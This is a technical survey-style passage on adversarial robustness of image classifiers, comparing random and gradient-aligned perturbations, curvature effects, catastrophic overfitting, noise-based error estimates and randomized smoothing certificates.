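The two terms for random perturbations are equal near size 14.4, where the slope of the root-mean-square curve is 1.5. At size 20, the curvature term alone reduces the margin to zero, so half the draws change the label.

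The response stays close to linear over a much wider range of sizes for the random probe than for the gradient-aligned one. Curvature adds 10% to the gradient-aligned response at a size of 0.2, but to the random response only at about 6.6. Any claim that the network is linear up to some size therefore has to specify the probe. The sensitivity gap also grows before either curve looks strongly bent, from about 55 at the smallest size to 67 where the gradient-aligned probe changes the label. The slope of the gradient-aligned curve at that point is still only 1.17.

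The last two rows require some caution because a curvature measured near the photograph may not hold as far away as a length of 20, which is 92 brightness steps per value. It is safer to measure the average bend at those sizes directly, using pairs of opposite perturbations. Averaging over pairs also shows the curvature term at sizes too small for it to affect the flip rate. At size 2, the term is 0.04, while the average of 100 unpaired draws has a standard error of 0.03, most of which pairing removes.

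#### Flip rates above one half

With two classes and a linear margin, if a perturbation lowers the margin enough to change the label, the opposite perturbation raises the margin by the same amount and does not change the label. The two are equally likely, so at most half of random perturbations can change the label, however large they are. A flip rate clearly above 50%, such as the 88% at size 30, therefore means the margin is curved.

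With more than two classes, even a linear network can have a flip rate above 50%, because one perturbation may change the prediction from "ship" to "truck" while the opposite perturbation changes it from "ship" to "bird". The 50% limit still applies to the share of draws that push the ship's logit below one chosen rival's logit. Clipping can also break the limit, because a perturbation and its opposite are usually no longer opposites after clipping.

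A nonlinear network can also have a flip rate below 50%. At size 14.4, curvature raises the rate from 2.7% to 18%. Applying the linear flip-rate formula to that 18% would place the boundary 0.24 away, but the gradient-aligned probe reaches it at 0.41.

### Parallel lines

If both curves are straight lines of slope one, both probes are in their linear range. For a single output in ℓ2, the lines should be a factor of √d apart, which is 1.74 powers of ten for the ship photograph. Only the height of the lines relative to the margin distinguishes a robust network from a fragile one.

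Lines that are parallel but too close together suggest that the computed direction is only partly aligned with the gradient. If they are too far apart, the random probe may be shorter than intended, or its noise may be concentrated where the gradient is small. To find the cause, one can check the perturbations' lengths in a common norm, then compare the computed gradient with finite differences.

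Parallel lines, even at the right separation, may appear only because the grid of perturbation sizes ends too early. In the worked sweep, anyone who stopped at a size of 0.1 would see two nearly straight lines and predict a label change at 0.5. The next step is to extend the grid until each probe changes the label or reaches the limit of valid pixel values.

#### Brain models with shuffled noise as a control

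McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, ran a sweep on networks that predict activity in the human visual system. Each model was an existing image network, left unchanged, with an added linear layer trained to predict the scanner-measured responses of small volumes of brain tissue. The output was a predicted response, so there was no label to change. For each image, they searched for one perturbation to raise the response and another to lower it, and kept the larger change. As a control, they shuffled the perturbation's values, which keeps its size but destroys its arrangement.

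The 14 standard networks already responded strongly to gradient-aligned perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 1, the smallest size tested. Spread evenly over the 150,528 input values, a perturbation of this size changes each value by about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 brightness scale. Shuffled noise had almost no effect at any size in the plot.

The random-noise control shows that the direction of the perturbation matters, not just its size. But it does not show that the standard networks are unusually fragile, because first-order theory predicts that random noise has about 1/388 of the effect of a gradient-aligned perturbation of the same size in any network with this many inputs. On linear axes, the response to random noise therefore looks like a flat line at zero. The standard networks' greater sensitivity compared with robustly trained ones is much better evidence of fragility, since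 both predicted brain responses about equally well.

The curves are less useful for studying curvature because they start at a perturbation size where the standard networks may already be outside their linear range. McNeal and Ratan Murty used five equal steps for a perturbation of size 5. If they used fewer steps at smaller sizes, part of any change in slope could come from the extra steps.

### Early bending

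When the gradient-aligned curve departs from its initial slope well before the label changes, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is unreliable. The boundary is closer than predicted if the curve bends upward, as for the ship photograph, and further away along the line of the perturbation if it bends downward. With a curvature of −8, for example, the fall in margin would be 8ε − 4ε², which only just reaches 4 at a size of 1, twice the linear prediction. With any more negative curvature, the second-order model predicts no label change along this line.

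Such curves date from the first work on gradient-aligned probes, in which Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of a digit network while moving one image of a 4 in both directions along the sign of the loss gradient. The logits looked piecewise linear. The network recognised the 4 only in a narrow range around the original image, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions rather than small pockets, though the plot covers only one image. The plot also shows why the margin needs care with ten classes, since a different wrong class can have a higher logit than the correct one on each side, even if every logit follows a straight line.

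*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the measured perturbation size needed to cause an error on each image with the linear prediction. The two agreed closely for images that needed only a small perturbation, and less closely as the required size grew.

The following table shows how strongly curvature can affect an attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of ℓ∞ size 4/255, before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples.

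| Attack | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| 7 gradient steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20 gradient steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

For the original network, a single step missed errors in more than a third of all images, but for the fine-tuned network it was almost as effective as 20 steps. The fine-tuned network also had much lower curvature. To test whether lower curvature contributed to the robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on how much the gradient changed over a short distance. At 8/255, accuracy under a 20-step search rose from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for training on adversarial examples. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. This is good evidence that curvature affects robustness, although the penalty may also have changed the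 margins and gradient lengths.

#### Other causes of an early bend

A bend in the curve can come from the choice of output. Even if the ship network were exactly linear, its cross-entropy loss would rise by 0.68 between size 0 and size 0.5, more than nine times the 0.07 that the loss gradient predicts. The overall margin also has a corner where a new rival class overtakes the old one. Plotting the difference between the same two logits throughout removes both effects. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) supports this choice because its bound depends on the curvature of the margin function, which allows the individual logits to curve strongly as long as they curve together.

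If the bend remains, the next test is to compute the gradient again at the perturbed image and compare it with the original gradient. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses two such comparisons for the training loss. One is the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of a step. The other is the slope along the step at its end, divided by the slope at its start.

The second comparison detects some curvature that the cosine misses. Suppose the ship's gradient lies exactly along the direction with curvature 8. At a perturbation size of 0.41, the gradient has grown from 8 to 11.3, so the ratio of slopes is 1.41, but the gradient still points the same way, so the cosine is 1.

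### A plateau

The gradient-aligned response sometimes rises and then stays level. Perhaps the simplest cause is that the output can't move any further. If the probability of "ship" starts at 0.98, it can fall by at most 0.98, even if the margin keeps falling. Clipping can also cause a plateau at large perturbation sizes. Plotting the logit difference against the perturbation's length after clipping checks for both.

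Saturation can make the start of a curve flat as well. *SOAR* (2020) analyses a linear classifier followed by a sigmoid, which turns one score into a probability. When the classifier is confident and correct, both the gradient and the curvature of the loss are close to zero at the image. A second-order model of the loss then fails too, so adding a curvature term does not fix a poor choice of output. For the ship photograph with a linear margin, the second-order model predicts that the loss rises by 0.21 at size 0.5, but it actually rises by 0.68.

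If the logit difference itself levels off, the perturbation may have reached a region where the chosen direction no longer lowers the margin. A repeated gradient search at the same perturbation sizes will then usually find a larger response. If the search's response also levels off, the network may be resistant at those sizes, or gradient masking may have made both probes ineffective.

A search that doesn't use gradients helps distinguish these explanations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran one on a larger network trained with their curvature penalty. The network kept 44.5% accuracy under this search and 41.1% under gradient searches of 40 and 100 steps. The lowest logit differences found by the two methods were also similar for all but a few images. These results make masking unlikely, though a stronger search could still find more errors.

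A level section at the left end of the random curve is usually numerical error, and 64-bit arithmetic should restore a slope of one.

### A dip at intermediate sizes

A larger step along the gradient can cause fewer errors than a smaller one, so a plot of accuracy against perturbation size can dip and then recover. This can happen in the second-order model if the curvature reduces the fall in margin. If the ship network had a curvature of −6 along the gradient, its margin would fall by 8ε − 3ε². The label would change at ε = 0.67 and change back at ε = 2. Someone who tested only ε = 0.5 and ε = 2.5 would miss the change and conclude that the network was robust to the probe.

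*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) reports this pattern in networks trained on one-step perturbations of a fixed size. During such training, networks can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under a repeated search suddenly falls to zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, averaged over three training runs.

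| Training method | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 50-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, full size | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| One step, with intermediate sizes checked | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Seven steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% |

The first network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which is a warning sign. Kim and colleagues tested 100 points along the one-step direction for each image and measured the share of images that were classified correctly at both ends but incorrectly somewhere between. This share stayed at zero throughout training for the networks trained with repeated search, but rose in the one-step network when its resistance collapsed. The squared length of the loss gradient also rose, peaking at about 35 times its earlier value.

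Kim and colleagues then changed the training method to see whether the fixed size was responsible. The second method in the table tests points one third and two thirds of the way along the step, as well as the end, and trains on the smallest perturbation that causes an error. This prevented the collapse, seemingly because the method chooses the size for each image. Its perturbations were also smaller on average, but ordinary one-step training still collapsed when Kim and colleagues gave it the same average size in each epoch.

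Teymourian and colleagues tested the one-step attack at many sizes on a network that had collapsed after training at 8/255. They included negative sizes, which move the image in the opposite direction. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and −6/255 but high at −2/255 and 6/255. It changed smoothly near zero, so they considered a second-order model reasonable there. But no single second-order curve can follow all these rises and falls, and a sweep that skipped 2/255 would have missed the drop nearest zero.

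#### When the one-step curve misses the collapse

A network can be vulnerable even when its curve shows no dip. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under a ten-step search fell to zero before steps of 20% of the full length became more damaging than full steps. So for a time, the damaging perturbations lay away from the line that the one-step sweep followed.

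A short search can also miss the failure. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network every 100 batches during training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step search fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and ten-step directions fell from 0.82 to zero. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step search rose to 86%, so a sweep using one and three steps would have shown an improvement.

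Sampling error, or a separate search that fails at some sizes, can produce a similar dip. The next test is to keep one direction fixed and use a much finer grid around the dip, as Kim and colleagues did, then repeat the search with at least ten steps. Curves for individual images are also worth checking because the average may hide a deep dip in a small group. In Pan's experiment, 16% of the initially resistant images failed at least 100 batches before the median image did, and those that failed early tended to start with smaller margins.

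### Random response above the gradient response

If the random curve lies above the gradient-aligned curve at very small ℓ2 perturbation sizes, either the measurement is wrong or the computed gradient is uninformative. The two probes may have different lengths, or the gradient may have been computed for a different output. The next test is to take a finite difference along the computed gradient direction, at the smallest size still above the numerical error.

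At larger sizes, curvature can lift the random curve above the gradient-aligned curve even when the gradient is correct. Suppose the ship's gradient-aligned response stopped growing at 6, perhaps because the line entered a flat region. The root-mean-square random response would be 4.9 at size 20 and 10 at size 30, so the curves would cross between those sizes. Clipping could produce the same crossing by reducing contrast, which affects nearly every random draw in the same way. Repeating the measurements at those sizes without clipping, and with both signs of each perturbation, helps to separate the two causes.

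The root-mean-square change across random draws can also mislead, because it counts rises and falls in the margin equally, although only falls can change the predicted label. Goodfellow and colleagues note that noise often lowers the training loss. A large random response may therefore come partly from draws that make the network more confident. One should compare the signed average and the flip rate before concluding that random noise does more damage.

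If random noise changes labels that the gradient-aligned probe does not, a repeated gradient search should start from the most damaging random perturbation. If the search keeps the most damaging point it visits, its result will be at least as damaging as that perturbation. Any further fall in the margin shows that the gradient is still useful away from the original image. If there is none, the next test is a search without gradients.

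## Whether response to noise predicts vulnerability to attack

Two groups of researchers draw nearly opposite conclusions from the gap between a classifier's robustness to random perturbations and its robustness to directed ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that errors under heavy noise and errors under tiny directed changes have the same cause, a decision boundary close to the image, so measuring one should give an estimate of the other. Sutton and colleagues argue that a network can withstand large random perturbations even when an adversarial example lies very close to the image, so random sampling is an inefficient way to find such examples.

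### Noise of different lengths

Both arguments rest on the flip-rate formula for a flat boundary. Solved for the distance to the boundary, it gives

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where μ is the flip rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In an example from Ford and colleagues, the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. With 3,072 inputs the noise has a length of about 5.5, which is 24 times that distance. Sutton and colleagues used noise only 1 to 10 times as long as the attack.

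The table shows how much this difference matters for a flat boundary and 3,072 inputs. The last column gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one label change.

| Noise length divided by distance to the boundary | Flip rate | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 1 in 70 million | 200 million |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1,100 |
| 24 | 1% | 300 |
| 55 | 16% | 17 |

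Random sampling is very unlikely to succeed in the first row and succeeds easily in the last, so both groups can be right about the noise they consider. Sutton and colleagues' finding that random sampling needs exponentially many samples applies only to noise at a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary, not to noise that grows with √d. For an ImageNet network with 150,528 inputs, noise must be about 167 times as long as the distance to the boundary to flip the prediction 1% of the time.

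Larger noise moves the noisy copies far from the original image. At σ = 0.1, a typical pixel value changes by about 25 brightness steps. Inferring that the boundary is 0.23 away from errors at a distance of 5.5 requires assuming that the boundary stays nearly flat in between. Whether noise predicts vulnerability therefore depends mostly on how well that assumption holds in trained networks.

### What errors in noise imply

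Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary assumption on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy images. The prediction was least accurate for a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially, on perturbed images from a gradient search, whose nearest known errors were further away than predicted from its response to noise. The search stopped at a perturbation length of 1, so the test cannot establish whether the prediction holds at larger distances.

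In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a panda, noise predicted the distance to one wrong class reasonably well but not the distance to another. With noise of σ = 0.08, the classifier labelled the panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which predicts a boundary 0.246 away. A search for that class found an error at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If a boundary that close were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". Either noise changes this photograph's label very often, or the region labelled "indri" is much smaller than a flat boundary would make it.

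Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the network. It implies that if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example above, at least half lie within 0.23. To keep half of them at least 0.5 away from any error at σ = 0.1, a network would need an error rate in noise below about 3 in 10 million. The five networks they tested were already close to this limit, so the main way to move errors further from noisy images is to make fewer errors in noise.

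The theorem is about noisy images, however, and an attacker usually starts from a clean one. Suppose a network classifies everything within 5.7 of a clean image correctly and everything beyond that incorrectly. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5 and exceeds 5.7 in about 1% of draws, so the error rate is 1%, as before. But the nearest error is now 5.7 from the clean image instead of 0.23. Errors on noisy images therefore do not guarantee that there is an adversarial example near the clean image.

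Results from an adversarially trained MNIST network suggest that response to noise does not always predict vulnerability to attack. Ford and colleagues found that the network resisted small adversarial perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. They call this a special case and attribute it to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

This exception also limits a check they recommend for new defences, which is to measure accuracy under Gaussian noise. They tried it on several ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had appeared to work only because gradient searches failed against them. None improved accuracy in noise. If a defence appears to help against attack but not in noise, that is a good reason to look for gradient masking, but the MNIST network shows that the gain against attack can be real.

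### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also be used to turn a classifier into one with a guarantee against attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the image.

#### The certified radius

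Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier labels at least a share p of an image's noisy copies "cat". An attacker then moves the image by δ. We want to know how small the share of "cat" could become if we know only p about the base classifier.

Shifting the image makes noisy copies more likely if they lie far along δ and less likely if they lie the other way. The worst base classifier is therefore one whose errors all lie as far along δ as possible. Its boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the shift, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂, so the share of "cat" is still at least

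Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above one half, and "cat" still wins, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For more than two classes, let p_A be a lower bound on the share of the winning class and p_B an upper bound on the share of every other class. The radius is then (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Cohen and colleagues usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). They also prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about the base classifier.

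Suppose σ = 0.25 and the base classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of the cat photograph as "cat". The true share could be slightly below 99%, so we use a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, about 98.9%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or 0.57. Even if all 100,000 copies were labeled "cat", the certified radius would be only about 0.95, because a sample of that size could miss a very small share of errors.

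The formula for R is the one Ford and colleagues use, with μ = 1 − p. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives 0.23 in both cases, but the meaning of this value depends on the classifier and the starting image.

| Classifier and starting image | What the distance of 0.23 means |
|---|---|
| Flat boundary, original image | The exact distance to the nearest error |
| Ordinary network, original image | An estimate, which may be too large or too small |
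| Any classifier, noisy copies | At least half of them lie within this distance of an error |
| Smoothed classifier, original image | No shorter perturbation changes the prediction |

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may misclassify the cat photograph, or an image at distance 0.01 from it, without much effect on the share of noisy copies labelled "cat". Someone who certifies a network this way and then runs it once per image, without noise, has no guarantee.

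This distinction also limits an objection from Sutton and colleagues, who argue that certifying robustness with random noise takes exponentially many samples because label changes are so rare. The objection is sound when small noise is used to look for weaknesses in the base classifier, but smoothing doesn't have to find any label changes. If they are rare, the certified radius is larger, and Cohen and colleagues used the same number of samples, 100,000, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

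With σ = 0.25, the classifier was both correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on 49% of 500 ImageNet images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, and raising σ to 1 reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%. These radii are small for such large images. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about a third of a brightness step.

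Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the graphics processor used in the experiments. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them. With 100 copies, the procedure declined to answer on 12% of images because no class clearly won. An attacker who cannot change the winning class may still be able to make the procedure abstain by bringing that class's share of the predictions close to one half.

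#### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in robustness certification because it scales to large networks and works regardless of their design. However, smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary base classifiers are not robust to Gaussian noise, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). A tight certificate also typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

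Lin and colleagues replace most of those runs with a calculation that uses the Jacobian of the network's features to approximate how input noise spreads the logits. They then sample class probabilities from a simpler distribution fitted to that spread. They report that this reduces the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices, without training on noise.

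They argue on theoretical grounds that the certificate stays valid, but their confidence bound covers sampling from the fitted distribution, while Cohen and colleagues sample from the network itself. If the network is far from linear over the range of the noise, the fitted distribution may overstate the share of the winning class. The linear estimators of Han and colleagues became less accurate as σ grew for the same reason. The faster certificate therefore needs checking against direct sampling on at least some images before anyone relies on it.

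### Training against one probe and measuring the other

Experiments show some connection between a network's response to noise and its response to attack, but the strength of that connection depends on the training method. Training a network to resist one therefore does not always make it resist the other by a predictable amount.

#### Training on noise

Sutton and colleagues retrained their two-class CIFAR-10 networks with fresh random noise added to every image. The table shows results on test images, averaged over nine pairs of classes. The attack follows the single gradient ray used in their main experiment, and the fourth column counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

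| Noise during training | Typical noise length | Accuracy | Images the attack could flip | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Ball of radius 3.2 | 3.2 | 92.7% | 96% | 0.51 |
| Cube, ±0.1 per value | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Cube, ±0.5 per value | 16 | 88.6% | 93% | 0.82 |

Sutton and colleagues conclude that noise training does little to protect against attack and that large noise reduces accuracy a lot. The table supports both conclusions. After noise training, the attack succeeds on slightly more images, and its average length is shorter. Accuracy falls by about one percentage point or less at a noise length of 3.2, but by nearly five at 16.

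The shorter attacks do not prove that the boundary moved closer. A single ray gives only an upper limit on the distance, and on 10% of images it failed to change the ordinary networks' predictions even at a length of 5. Noise training may have made the gradient a better guide to the boundary, which would shorten the attack without changing the true distance. A repeated gradient search on both sets of networks would show whether this happened. The larger noise also seems to lengthen the attacks again, from 0.51 to 0.82. However, Sutton and colleagues warn that the less accurate networks misclassify many of the images closest to the boundary, which removes those images from the average.

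Ford and colleagues did use a 100-step search, and found that noise training moderately improved resistance to attack. They trained larger networks on all the classes at once, with noise levels drawn from zero up to a maximum. Their evidence is stronger because they used a better attack, but the differences in networks and noise may explain part of the disagreement.

The response to noise changed much more. On ImageNet, noise training with σ up to 0.4 raised an Inception v3 network's average accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. The improvement was narrow in some respects. Accuracy on images with altered contrast fell from 45.2% to 39.0%, and accuracy at the strongest level of Gaussian noise fell from 57% to 10% when the noisy images were saved as JPEG files, although the compression was hard to see.

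#### Adversarial training

In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, adversarial training increased both the distance to the nearest known error and the noise level that caused a 1% error rate. Compared with noise training, it had a larger effect on the distance but a smaller effect on the noise level. Which method ranked higher would therefore depend on the probe, and could also depend on the perturbation size.

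Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' network under a 20-step attack from almost zero to more than half. Someone who tested such a network only with noise would have seen that it had improved, but would probably have underestimated by how much.

Better resistance to attack also does not guarantee better resistance to every random or natural change. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate on images with the most severe contrast change, compared with 85% for the ordinary network.

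#### Penalising curvature

The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also improved accuracy under attack, though less than adversarial training did. The effect of such a penalty on the response to noise should depend on which curvature it removes, as the ship photograph shows.

Suppose first that the only curvature is 8, along the gradient. Removing it moves the boundary from 0.41 to 0.5, so an attack has to be about a fifth longer. The typical response to small noise doesn't reveal this change, because it depends on the gradient, which stays the same. The flip rate at large noise sizes does reveal it, falling from 13% to 8% at a noise length of 20.

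Suppose instead that the curvature is spread over many other directions, averaging 0.02. Removing it lowers the flip rate for random perturbations of length 20 from 50% to 8% but leaves the gradient-aligned probe's path to the boundary unchanged. A training method can therefore make a network much more robust to random noise without making a gradient-aligned attack harder. These are predictions of the second-order model, not measurements on trained networks, but they show why judging such a method requires both probes.

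### What typical sensitivity does predict

Typical sensitivity is more clearly related to how well a network performs on new, unperturbed data. Researchers have found this link in both fully connected and convolutional networks. Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity as the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, averaged over test images. To separate sensitivity from failure to learn, they mostly compared networks that had reached 100% training accuracy.

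Training on random labels raised the norm, as did computing each update from the whole training set instead of from small batches. Both changes usually hurt performance on new data. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, lowered the norm. The norm was also lower near training images than at random places in the input space, so comparisons between networks have to use the same choice of inputs. Within a single network, the norm helped predict which test images the network would classify correctly.

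Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the class probabilities. The Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well, probably in part because it does not reflect softmax saturation. A low norm of the probability Jacobian may therefore reflect large margins as much as a weak response to input changes. The influence of margins helps the norm predict errors on new data but makes it a less direct measure of sensitivity.

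None of this shows that the norm predicts attacks, because two networks with the same Frobenius norm can have quite different steepest responses.

#### Noise inside the network

A more recent experiment suggests that input noise also misses some effects of training. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) add Gaussian noise to a network's activations (the values its internal units pass on) rather than its input. They raise the noise until the network gives its original prediction in at most half of the runs, and call that level the escape noise.

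For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels in the training data rose. Results for other networks and datasets were similar. When Ren and colleagues added noise to the inputs instead, they found no consistent relationship with the share of random labels.

Their explanation is that input noise reaches the inner layers only through the layers before them, so to first order it can produce only the internal changes that the earlier layers' Jacobian allows. Noise added directly to the activations has no such restriction. Differences in scale could also contribute, because noise of a given strength disturbs a network more if its activations are small. Dividing the noise by the typical size of the activations in each layer would test this.

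The result seems to conflict with Novak and colleagues, who found that random labels did raise sensitivity to inputs. But they measured the Jacobian norm, which is the slope of the probabilities at the image, while escape noise depends on how much noise it takes to make the label unstable. They also used fully connected networks. Input noise may therefore detect random labels in some networks and by some measures, but not reliably.

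Input noise did better at comparing images within one network. Both kinds of noise tended to destabilise unusual images sooner than typical ones, which agrees with existing scores for how much a network has memorised an image. Ren and colleagues note that those scores require training many networks, while escape noise requires only one.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

The average response misses attacks and the worst case is hard to compute, so some measures fall between the two. Probabilistic robustness, described earlier, requires the correct label under all but a small share ρ of random perturbations. Another option is a power mean of the responses, which raises each response to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. With q = 2 this is the root-mean-square response, and as q grows it approaches the worst case.

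Both approaches can in principle cover the whole range, but in a high-dimensional input space most practical settings stay near the average. For a linear network with 3,072 inputs, the table gives the fall or change in margin as a share of the worst case at the same ℓ2 size.

| Measure | Share of the worst case |
|---|---|
| Root-mean-square response (q = 2) | 1.8% |
| Power mean, q = 10 | 3.6% |
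| Fall exceeded by 1% of perturbations | 4.2% |
| Fall exceeded by one perturbation in a million | 8.6% |
| Power mean, q = 100 | 11% |
| Power mean, q = 1,000 | 32% |

The cat photograph lies 0.2 from the boundary, but a tolerance of 1% gives a robust distance of about 4.8. Reducing the tolerance to one in a million lowers this only to 2.3. As a measure of security against attack, either figure would be too large by a factor of more than ten.

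Large powers are also hard to estimate by sampling. A power mean cannot exceed the largest response in the sample, and the largest of 2,000 draws has only about 6% of the worst-case effect. The estimate for q = 100 would therefore be at most about 6%, when the true value is 11%. Methods that concentrate samples on the most damaging perturbations, such as the multi-level splitting of Webb and colleagues, are better suited to large powers.

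These measures are still useful when the perturbations are random and a known failure rate is acceptable. An engineer who can tolerate one error per thousand noisy images should use ρ = 0.001, because a worst-case measure would be too strict. Engineers should choose ρ to suit the application, not lower it in the hope of approximating an attacker.

### The size of the region assigned to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain vulnerability to attack by considering all inputs to which a network gives a probability above 0.9 for a class such as "cat". They argue that these inputs form a region that extends in so many directions that almost any image must lie close to it.

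To sample the region, they start from random noise images and follow the gradient until the probability of the chosen class exceeds 0.9. They then estimate the region's dimension with the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, ..., λ_d are the variances along perpendicular directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + ... + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + ... + λ_d²).

This measure equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction and d if the variation is equal in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class.

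Salvatore and colleagues relate dimension to distance by modeling the region as an ellipsoid. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point, which is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. They also report that, across 18 networks, lower dimension was associated with greater distance to the region and higher accuracy under attack.

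The model supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is 35 times the cat photograph's distance to its boundary. The random points in the model also resemble noise more than photographs. Some other property of trained networks must explain why the boundary is so close to real images.

The link across the 18 networks is more relevant evidence, but part of it could come from how the samples are made. The starting noise varies equally in every direction. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a small change to the noise, the samples keep nearly all of that variation and the participation ratio stays high. A network that needs a larger change is harder to move by following the gradient, so the ratio may partly measure resistance to attack itself.

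The fixed threshold is another complication. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires unusually high confidence from a robust network but not from a standard one. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence, and starting the search from photographs as well as noise, would show how much of the relationship remains.
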